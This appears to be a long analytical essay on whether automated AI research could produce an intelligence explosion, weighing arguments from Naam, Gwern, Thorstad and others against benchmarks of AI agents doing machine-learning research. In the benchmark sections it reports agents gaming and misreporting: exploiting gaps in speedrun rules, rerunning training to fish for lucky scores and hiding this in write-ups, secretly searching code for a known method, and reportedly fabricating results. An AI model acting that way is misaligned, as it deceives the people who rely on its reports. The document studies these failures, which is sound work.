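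Even if every premise holds, Reed's argument does little to show that research-level AI is far away. He makes an exception for coding, where Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. Much the same applies to AI research, because a company has records of its own experiments and can run new ones. Human researchers would also struggle to make a model good at winning elections without data on winning elections, so AI could match them at every part of their job and still face the same obstacle. His argument is a stronger objection to the idea that automating AI research would soon lead to automating everything else.

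### Proving a result and choosing a question

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord distinguishes proving a statement that somebody has already written down from finding a statement worth proving. People easily confuse the two when AI solves a famous problem. Computers took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and then most routine algebra, and AI is now taking over proof. But Ord points out that nobody has a good benchmark for asking good questions, or a good reward for teaching AI to ask them.

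He attributes the difficulty to the number of possible mathematical statements. Those short enough to fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach the interesting ones before the stars burned out if it worked through them in turn. Judging how interesting each statement is would not help, because there are too many to judge. A mathematician has to find good questions without generating more than a tiny fraction of the bad ones.

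Ord also measures how much of a theorem is already in the question. If a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the question "is this true?" contains 199 of them, and the answer supplies the last one. This measures information rather than effort, since a one-bit answer can take centuries to find. But coming up with the question can also take most of the effort. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem of his own that was straightforward to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the concepts to express it.

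AI research also involves a huge number of possibilities. Suppose a researcher has 30 possible changes to a training recipe and can include or leave out each one. That makes about a billion possible recipes, too many for any company to test. But she can try each change separately in 30 experiments and keep the ones that lower the loss. Each small improvement helps guide her search, whereas proving a dull theorem gives a mathematician little help in finding an interesting one. So AI may be able to improve a known recipe a good deal without being able to ask deep questions.

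The step-by-step method fails when changes help only in combination. Testing every pair takes another 435 experiments and testing every group of three takes 4,060, so someone soon has to guess which groups are promising. The score may also measure the wrong thing. Interconnects notes that there has long been a gap between models that are more accurate on paper and models that people find more useful. Ord's distinction therefore applies fully to choosing a new goal or approach, but much less to improving a known recipe. If known recipes can take AI past human experts, which Lambert doubts, the distinction may not slow progress much.

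### Why research taste is hard to train

Companies train models to code by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. A company could teach research taste the same way, by letting the model choose experiments and rewarding it when they turn out well, but the feedback is much worse than it is for coding.

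Testing research ideas is slow and expensive. If a test takes a minute to score a piece of code, one machine can score 1,440 attempts a day, but if an experiment takes three days, the same machine can score only about 120 research ideas a year. At $10,000 per experiment, scoring 100,000 attempts would cost $1 billion.

The scores are also noisy, because two training runs with the same recipe give slightly different results. Suppose results typically vary by one percentage point, and a new idea improves them by one point on average. A researcher needs about eight runs with the idea and eight without it to be reasonably sure that the gain is not luck. A company that runs only one of each to save money will often reward bad choices and punish good ones.

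Researchers could use small experiments instead, which need less compute, but the results may not hold in large ones. An idea might help small models learn something that large models learn anyway, so the benefit disappears as the model grows. Another idea might help only large models, so it would fail a small test. Two improvements can also conflict, for example if one speeds up training by storing numbers in a form that the other can't use. An AI that learned its research taste from small experiments might become very good at judging what helps small models but not what helps large ones, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

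Greenblatt suggested an exercise that takes less compute, in which models forecast the results of training runs. A company could use experiments it has already run, including large ones. It would show the model the plan, ask for a prediction and compare this with the known result, which would take almost no extra compute. This trains a skill that good researchers clearly have. But a company's records cover only ideas that somebody thought worth trying. A model could forecast those results well and still misjudge an unfamiliar idea, or never come up with one.

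People develop taste from the same slow and noisy feedback. A researcher who studies ten results a week sees about 5,000 in ten years, a small fraction of the 100,000 attempts in the example above. So a learner that generalises well doesn't need enormous amounts of feedback to develop taste. Current models may need that much, which is why Lambert and Greenblatt's disagreement about generalisation matters so much for predicting when research-level AI will arrive.

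### Findings that would count against the view

In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert says that "foundational, imagination-based AI breakthroughs" would change his mind. He presumably means something comparable to the invention of reasoning models. This is a fair test but not a very useful one. Earlier signs would be more helpful, since a breakthrough of that size might come only after AI had already automated most research.

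Evidence against this view could come from Anthropic. Willison (2026) quotes its prediction that Claude will find "compute multipliers" (changes that get more out of the same chips) "entirely by itself". If Claude did this regularly, it would refute the pessimism about data work in Lambert's 2025 essay, but not his position since October, which already allows for automated improvements to the current kind of model. An AI would refute that later position if it carried out the whole post-training of a leading model, including the last few per cent, without making the model worse at anything important.

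Companies could also test taste directly by giving an AI and several senior researchers the same hundred proposals, having each choose ten, and running all the chosen experiments at large scale. The proposals should include ideas unlike anything in the AI's training data. If the AI's choices did as well as the researchers' over several rounds, it would be hard to argue that AI's judgment was years behind its coding. Having AI agents do research from start to finish tests more of the job, but makes it harder to tell poor taste from poor execution.

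Reed's argument should be tested outside AI research. A company could train a model with no practice at a complicated board game, then have it play strong human players. Success at one game would prove little, but success at many unfamiliar tasks, with real opponents or customers deciding the result, would contradict his premise that skill requires practice.

The clearest evidence will be the time between the automated coder and research-level AI. If people would need three to ten years to get from one to the other, and an automated coder makes progress three times as fast, as Greenblatt guessed, the gap should be between one year and a little over three. A gap of ten years would vindicate Lambert's side. If a company's AI takes over all its programming and, a year later, is choosing experiments as well as the company's best researchers do, research was not much harder to automate than coding.

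## The view that automated research would speed progress only for a while

A third group of writers accepts that a company could close the gap between coding and research and build research-level AI, perhaps soon, but doesn't expect a lasting explosion. They think progress would speed up sharply when the AI took over the research, then slow down.

Two of the arguments for this view are quantitative. The first is that the returns to research fall too quickly for AI labour to keep up, and the second is that experiments need compute, which extra labour can't replace. Later sections test both claims against data. The other arguments are older and require little economics.

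### Naam's argument from complexity

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, first made this case in two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross. Hertling (2014) wrote a friendly rebuttal soon afterwards, *The singularity is still closer than it appears*.

Naam suggested that designing a mind might be like computational chemistry, where the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, a problem twice as large takes four times the work. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

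The 70% comes from a square root. An AI of intelligence 2 can do 2 units of design work, which is enough to build a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. But by the same rule, the team, with an intelligence of 1, could never have built an AI of intelligence 2.

Naam's second post used a better starting point, in which a mind of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 2. Difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, so a mind of intelligence 1 must be able to do the 4 units of work that building a 2 takes. If the work a mind can do is proportional to its intelligence, the new AI can do 8 units and build a successor of intelligence √8, or 2.83. The next generations reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4 but never passes it. If difficulty grew only in proportion to intelligence, each generation would be twice as intelligent as the last. One of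 Naam's readers tried several rules for how difficulty grows in a spreadsheet, and Naam concluded that almost any rule that makes difficulty grow faster than intelligence prevents a runaway.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a milder version of this view on its blog. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after time T it has grown roughly in proportion to T log T. Between times 10 and 1,000 it grows 300-fold, compared with 100-fold for growth at a constant rate. This growth never levels off, but it is too slow to be called an explosion. The post's author found it "very plausible" that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess.

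### Gwern's reply

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern points out that an AI could always copy itself, so its successor never has to be less intelligent. His more important objection is that Naam's series levels off only because every generation gets the same resources. With twice the compute, the AI of intelligence 2 could build one of intelligence 4, and with four times the compute, that AI could build one of intelligence 8. Gwern thinks a capable AI would find more compute, since nobody has come near the limit of the computing the Earth can support.

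In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so this answer doesn't apply. Better algorithms could have much the same effect as extra chips, but whether they would improve fast enough depends on the returns parameter.

Gwern also argues that complexity theory is a poor guide to practical difficulty because its best-known results concern exact solutions to the worst cases. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a standard example of a problem that rapidly gets harder as cities are added, but people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities and found a route within 0.05% of the shortest for 1.9 million. An AI likewise needs to design only a mind somewhat better than itself, not the best possible one.

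Even small advantages can have large effects. Gwern calculates that the best chess program of 2016 would have taken about 94% of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won 99.8% of five-game matches. He adds that an explosion can matter without continuing forever, depending on where it stops. One that levels off at four times human intelligence would still leave people far behind.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks complexity will keep AI close to the human level, but it is weaker against doubts about how fast AI will improve. If each step takes twice the compute of the one before, AI can still pass every human expert, but only as fast as compute becomes available.

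### Naam's case in 2026

Naam's September 2026 essay relies more on measurements than on analogies. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

Suppose, as a simplification, that each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement a fixed fraction as large. If the fraction is 1, the improvements continue indefinitely at the same size. If it is one fifth, an improvement of 10 points leads to another 2 points, then 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5. If it is one tenth, the total is 11.1. In the last two cases, AI would contribute to its own progress, but only modestly.

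Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's supporting arguments. Naam cites OpenAI data showing that AI automates only short pieces of the research process. Naam also argues that each gain in AI capability should speed up research by less than the last, while faster progress requires exponentially more compute and money, and sees no sign yet that progress is accelerating.

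Later evidence has weakened the last of these the most. METR, in a study that Patel cites, dated the acceleration at Anthropic to late 2025 and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it, though Smith cautions that the study relies on private data and on the company's own index of capability. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, two economists who also doubt that an explosion is likely, accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the one before. Their argument is stronger than Naam's because it doesn't depend on progress staying slow.

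Naam's estimate of the loop's strength has a different weakness because he measured a loop in which AI does short tasks and people do the rest, and research-level AI would change that loop. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) finds that the most uncertain relationship is the effect of more capable models on the speed of algorithmic progress, which is also what full automation would change most. Ord shows that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, since stronger returns later can make up for weak returns earlier. Naam says that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

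In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. This challenges Aschenbrenner's argument, which relied on running the equivalent of 100 million researchers. People who work on the same subject at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, a problem economists call "stepping on toes." If output grew only with the square root of the number of agents, a million agents would produce a thousand times as much as one agent.

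Naam still expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of almost any other technology. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog and is agnostic about an intelligence explosion, wrote in his introduction that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not one happens.

### Thorstad and the burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not given nearly enough evidence for it. He rejects the hypothesis that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and focuses on the growth that is supposed to follow.

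An intelligence explosion would require extraordinarily fast growth. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to increase a thousandfold, so most people who expect an explosion assume faster growth than that. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad warns that growth of this kind rarely lasts. World population rose so quickly in the twentieth century that, in a famous 1960 model, it became infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

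Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest take longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs. In the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad argues that using AI researchers wouldn't solve this, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

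He uses computer chips to make the same point against Bostrom. Keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, took an eighteenfold increase in research effort between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom had assumed that the effort behind chips' steady improvement was roughly constant.

But these figures support Thorstad's argument less than he thinks. Over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled just over four times. If the chips had been doing the research, so that labour grew as fast as the number of transistors, it would have grown much faster than the difficulty, and Moore's law would have sped up. An explosion can therefore happen even as ideas get harder to find, provided AI labour grows faster than the difficulty. However, Ord notes that the chip industry also needed growing amounts of capital,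 so more labour might not have been enough.

Thorstad's better objection to Bostrom is that a chip with a million times as many transistors isn't a million times as intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

Ord's paper doesn't mention Thorstad, but it contains a reply to part of his argument. Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that consistently grows exponentially. Chess and Go programs receive Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, so a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade is therefore improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning. Thorstad's opponents could answer him with these odds or with METR's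 time horizons, though Ord warns that an AI's time horizon could become infinite while it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job. Neither answer settles much, because the feedback loop depends on how much each improvement adds to the AI's research ability, and neither measure shows that.

Thorstad also mentions physical limits, such as how much further transistors can shrink when they are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits matter less for a software intelligence explosion, which uses existing chips, although even the best possible algorithms could get only limited performance from those chips.

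Thorstad's objection to the philosopher David Chalmers is stronger. Chalmers claimed that more intelligent designers always build proportionately more intelligent systems. As evidence, he argued that a small advantage in ability over the average person was enough for Alan Turing to invent a computer, while the average person invents nothing important. As Thorstad says, this is a single example from the start of the field, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. It can't show that the pattern would continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

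The hypothesis is ambitious, so it carries a heavy burden of proof. Patel and Aschenbrenner need much less, since about one very fast year would be enough for their argument. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Ord argues that AI could still be dangerous if it made progress ten times as fast and the pace then never increased again, because every year would bring a decade of progress.

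### The slowest link in the chain

Thorstad also argues, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, that a chain of tasks can't run faster than its slowest parts allow. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 90 days' worth of the work a hundredfold. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so the whole project takes 10.9 days, or about a ninth of the original time. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 10 days.

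The same arithmetic gives large rewards for automating the last few tasks:

| Share of the work sped up a hundredfold | Days for a 100-day project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10.9 | 9 times |
| 99% | 1.99 | 50 times |
| 100% | 1 | 100 times |

A company could therefore get only a modest speed-up from automating most of its research, then a very large one from automating the rest. This helps explain how Naam can be right that today's loop is weak and still be wrong about the loop after full automation.

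With research-level AI, no task has to be left to humans. The remaining delays would come from things researchers wait for, such as experiments running on chips. The calculation also assumes that the project keeps the same mix of tasks. If automated researchers wasted fewer experiments, as Aschenbrenner expects, the time spent waiting for results would shrink too.

### The time it takes to train a successor

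A better training method doesn't help with research until someone has trained a model with it, and training a leading model takes about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which the organization describes as a rough research note, examines whether this delay would stop the loop.

The note starts from an estimate that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. When retraining is included, doubling the overall pace also requires halving the training time. A company can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half the time if the work divides well enough among the chips. The pace then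 doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% more software progress.

That calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also built a spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives while training runs are still long and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before the model's equations give infinite capability. Forethought expects real progress to reach some limit before then.

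| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months if the first run takes 30 days | Months if the first run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In this model, retraining makes the explosion last two to three and a half times as long but doesn't prevent it. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs are already much shorter when it begins, or AI improves a lot without training a new model. In the row closest to Forethought's central estimate, where the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion lasts more than two years. Retraining is therefore a much stronger objection to an explosion that takes weeks than to one that takes a few years.

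Improvements that need no retraining may be less of an exception than they seem. An AI can rewrite its scaffold (the prompts and tools around the model) in seconds, but Ord thinks such fast loops would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. He expects the slower loops to determine the pace of progress, and each of those probably has a minimum duration.

In Ord's resulting picture, progress speeds up for a while as AI shortens each trip round the loop, settles into steady exponential growth once the trips can't get any shorter, and later levels off as AI approaches some limit on its abilities. The steady phase could be very fast. If the shortest possible trip took ten days and each trip made AI 10% better on some measure, AI would be about 30 times better after a year, or 36 trips.

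## How well AI systems do machine-learning research today

Several groups have measured how far AI is from doing a researcher's job by giving AI systems research problems and judging their work. The best systems now match or beat skilled people on problems where a program can score each attempt, but even the newest do much worse on problems that require deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean.

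### Problems with a score

METR's RE-Bench (2024) consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a training script run faster. Human experts and AI agents (models that work on a task on their own using software tools) got the same starting code, chips and scoring program. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high.

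Agents have since overtaken people on many problems like these. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs won't become 52 times as fast. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that the test runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. The human figure covers only one working day, and in RE-Bench people gained more from extra time than agents did.

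Scores like these also don't show how much faster people work when they use the model. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a training script. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two models rather than AI with no AI.

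Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a larger public test on the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. It tested 18 AI models in 153 runs, using a version of the contest that counts training steps. These models, working as agents, could change the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the small model after each batch of text) and a few related settings. According to Plushcap's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a summary of the test, the starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the claimed human record was 2,600.

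Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ranks Fable 5 first with 2,726 training steps, which closes 82% of the gap to the human record. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%. Fable 5 had cut the count to 3,010 after one day, and it made the other half of its gain over the rest of a run that lasted more than a week. Unlike the agents of 2024, it used the extra time well. But the leading models mostly found techniques that people already knew.

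Quick trials help AI agents a great deal. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that the researcher Andrej Karpathy used to improve his own small language model. In about two days it tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time by 11%. An agent can make progress even if 97% of its changes fail, as long as each failure takes only a few minutes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the same approach on a larger scale. After about 10,000 training runs, its agents beat a human result of 2,990 steps by 60 steps.

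The newest models are better still. One task in Vals AI's *RSI Index* gives an agent 24 hours and one chip to write a program that compresses a text as much as possible. For $443, Claude Fable 5.2 wrote a program that needed 1.2505 bits per byte of text, within 1% of a specialised compression program. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, wrote one that did 9% worse than the specialised program.

An agent can also cheat to raise its score. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 set a new speed record for training a small image-recognition network, but it also exploited gaps in the rules.

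Agents can sometimes design the experiments too, if people supply the problem and the scoring method. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model ended up no better than its supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would have when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

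This is impressive, but Anthropic had picked small models so that each training run would take less than two hours, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells. Small experiments can mislead human researchers in the same way, so a human team might have done no better. Someone would still need to find out which of the agents' discoveries work at full size.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

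*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that can't be scored automatically. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up or remember the findings. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

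Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, a separate budget for experiments, and access to the web. The agents handled almost all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. This was better than expected, since nine of eleven collaborators had predicted in a survey beforehand that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

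Both papers were graded poorly, one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, called its choices of experiment and method "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the other, objected that the agent had tried only a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

Both graders thought the agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the graders' own early ideas, but the agents ran into trouble when they tested them. The persona agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after five hours because it showed some basic positive results. The other agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours and tried no new ones after that, though it had more than 100 hours left.

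Tests this quick are often wrong. If the gain from an idea is about as big as the usual variation between runs, a single comparison will make the idea look harmful about a quarter of the time, so a researcher who drops ideas after one such test will discard many good ones.

The agents could ask another AI to review each draft, and in fifteen rounds of revision it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders made later, such as the use of hand-picked examples. But it listed the serious problems among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also put too much trust in an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

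Kirgis and colleagues list several weaknesses of their method. It covered only two papers. The graders knew that AI had done the work, and they may have preferred their own approaches to the problem. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to superintelligence. However, anonymous conference reviewing would have been a poor substitute. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results showed that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try.

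Another weakness is that no human had to do the same work in six days. The human researchers had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and that the graders complained about the choice of experiments rather than the number. This is a good reason to accept their diagnosis of what went wrong, but it doesn't show that the agents did worse than a competent researcher would have done in a week.

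A reader of AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, raised a different objection, that how well an agent budgets time and decides when work is good enough may depend as much on the software around the model as on the model. The team had partly tested this by repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for agents. An outer loop sent Sol back to work if it stopped early.

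Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing its chosen method properly. It found a more realistic dataset than Opus had used but still made no new contribution. Using a different model and different software therefore made little difference to the result, although the agent wasted its budget in a different way.

### Rediscovering a human method

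*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an open-ended test by Epoch AI with a numerical result. Agents had to invent a training method that worked as well as one from a recent paper by human researchers.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, a training method that also uses written feedback, such as error messages. In ordinary reinforcement learning on code or mathematics, a model gets a single number for each attempt, which doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. In SDPO, the model processes its attempt again with the feedback included, and training moves it towards what it would have written with that feedback. This provides guidance on every part of the answer instead of one score at the end.

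Epoch AI gave each agent 3,000 hours of chip time, or about two weeks on eight chips, and no internet access. Each agent had to propose ideas, program them, analyse the results and keep going until it succeeded or gave up. The table compares the models' results with SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
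| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement over the existing method |
| GPT-6 Astra | Had probably memorised the paper | The highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO, but still short of the original |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Had probably memorised the paper | Tried SDPO and abandoned it after several failed experiments |
| Claude Fable 5, in a separate test | Had the paper's text | Still short of the original |

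Even Sol's 15% was not much of a discovery, because Sol seems to have copied older methods. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own reruns in its write-up. R&D World reports that OpenAI, in its own documentation for GPT-5.6, acknowledged other cases of Sol cheating and making up research results.

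Kirgis and colleagues found nothing like this in their main agents, which dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The task may explain the difference. Epoch AI asked for a higher score, which an agent can get by luck, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would survive review, and their agents found it easier to satisfy a reviewer by claiming less. Either way, a company using such agents would need people to check their work, which would take up some of the labour saved.

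Because the newer models know about SDPO, their scores can't show whether they are better at inventing methods. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" and then didn't mention SDPO in its write-up. Any test built on a published paper will lose its value once new models have trained on that paper, since scores could then rise because models remember the paper rather than because they have become better at research.

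A lack of good ideas also can't be the whole explanation, because models that knew the answer still failed to match it. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's claim that Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. One likely reason is that a paper doesn't fully specify the experiment. When the first attempt to reproduce a method fails, a researcher has to decide whether the method is bad or the code has a mistake, and Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that was known to work.

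The comparison with SDPO is harsh in one respect, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had succeeded, and most attempts to invent a training method fail. If ten human researchers each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet, perhaps none of them would match SDPO. So Sol's 15% doesn't mean that it is 15% as good as a human researcher. To make that comparison, Epoch AI would need to know how an ordinary researcher does under the same conditions.

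Limits on Fable 5 may explain part of its failure. Kirgis and colleagues say that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research, so they did not test it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in other tests Fable 5 flagged some science questions as risky and passed them to a weaker model. Such limits did not stop Fable 5 from coming first in Prime Intellect's test, however, and they can't explain Sol's failure.

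### Choosing a better next step than a researcher

Anthropic has tried to test research taste. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers took a detour that turned out badly while using Claude to investigate a problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64%.

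These figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because even a model with worse judgement could often improve on choices selected for being poor. Anthropic says the comparison is not like-for-like. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

The two results give a rough idea of the overall win rate. Suppose that a researcher goes wrong at one decision in four and makes a strong choice at the rest. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the time when the researcher went wrong and 20% of the time when the choice was strong, it would win 31% overall. It would win more than half only if the researcher went wrong at more than two thirds of decisions. This slightly understates the model's ability, because a suggestion that is as good as a strong choice doesn't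 count as a win. But it shows how much the 64% depends on which moments Anthropic picked.

Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge compared a step that had gone badly with one whose result it had to predict. It may also have favoured suggestions from a model like itself. With 129 cases, luck could move each win rate by about 8 percentage points in either direction. The rise from 51% to 64% is probably real, since the models were tested on the same cases, but its size is uncertain.

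The test is still useful for comparing one model with the next, which is how Anthropic uses it. A model that often has a better idea when a researcher is about to go wrong could also be a good source of second opinions, but someone has to know when to follow its advice. Always following it would mean giving up many strong choices, and a researcher who could already tell which of her choices were bad would need less advice.

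### Months of programming and a week of research

Ryan Greenblatt compared the two kinds of work more directly by using much the same set-up for both. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he gave agents two large software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work and whose results were easy and cheap to check. He spent an hour or two writing guidance and occasionally reminded the agents to continue or to tidy their code. On each project, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was low-quality, but one of the programs matched or beat a commercial product in some respects.

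Other people have seen similar results. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run), work that would have taken people weeks or months.

Agents can do so much of this work because they can write tests for it. An agent that builds a compiler can run thousands of small programs through it, see which ones fail, and fix the bugs one by one. It makes many bad decisions, but the tests expose most of them, and it can keep going for as long as somebody pays for it. Greenblatt thinks being able to check its own work helps an agent much more than having been trained on tasks that a company could check.

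He also gave the agents a hard problem in AI research. It too was easy to check, but it involved improving something that people had already optimised well. The agents made only as much progress on it as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas, choosing among them and deciding how long to spend on each. They mostly made small adjustments and lost a lot of time waiting for experiments.

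Greenblatt's research problem had a score, but the agents still did at least ten times worse on it than on programming, measured in human working time. This suggests that the lack of a score is not the only difficulty. A score can show an agent that an idea has failed, but the agent still has to come up with a better one. However, Greenblatt tried only one research problem, and he relied on his own judgement to estimate how long people would have taken.

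Little of the research at AI companies resembles the software projects. The exceptions Greenblatt gives include writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise description, building internal tools, and testing different instructions for a model. Most other research needs either expensive experiments or judgement. He still thinks AI could speed up this research a lot without matching the best researchers. As he understands it, much current progress comes from fairly unoriginal work, so very fast engineers with mediocre research taste would be valuable.

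### Why the agents fall short

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested would not have succeeded with a bigger budget. Opus left most of its money unspent and Sol ran out early, but their results were much the same. Extra time helped Fable 5 in the nanoGPT contest because it could see after each run whether a change had worked. In open-ended research, an agent that misreads its first results may use the extra time to defend a bad conclusion.

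Lack of effort explains somewhat more. Agents often stop when they could still improve their work, and both Greenblatt and Kirgis's team had to push them to continue. More thinking at each step also helped. In trial runs with Opus's extended reasoning switched off, the papers were so weak that the team didn't send them to the original authors. But Sol had a loop that kept it working and Opus went through many rounds of revision, and both spent much of that effort on ideas they should have abandoned.

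The agents had technical ability in the usual sense. They could survey a field, suggest plausible first ideas, write and repair code, and run hundreds of experiments. These stages are now largely automated, and so is tuning a method when a score is available. The agents did badly at choosing data that would make a fair test, working out what a negative result meant, and knowing when to start again. Judgement is the best single word for what they lacked, though Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the cause is weak creativity, faulty reasoning or an inability to abandon a conclusion.

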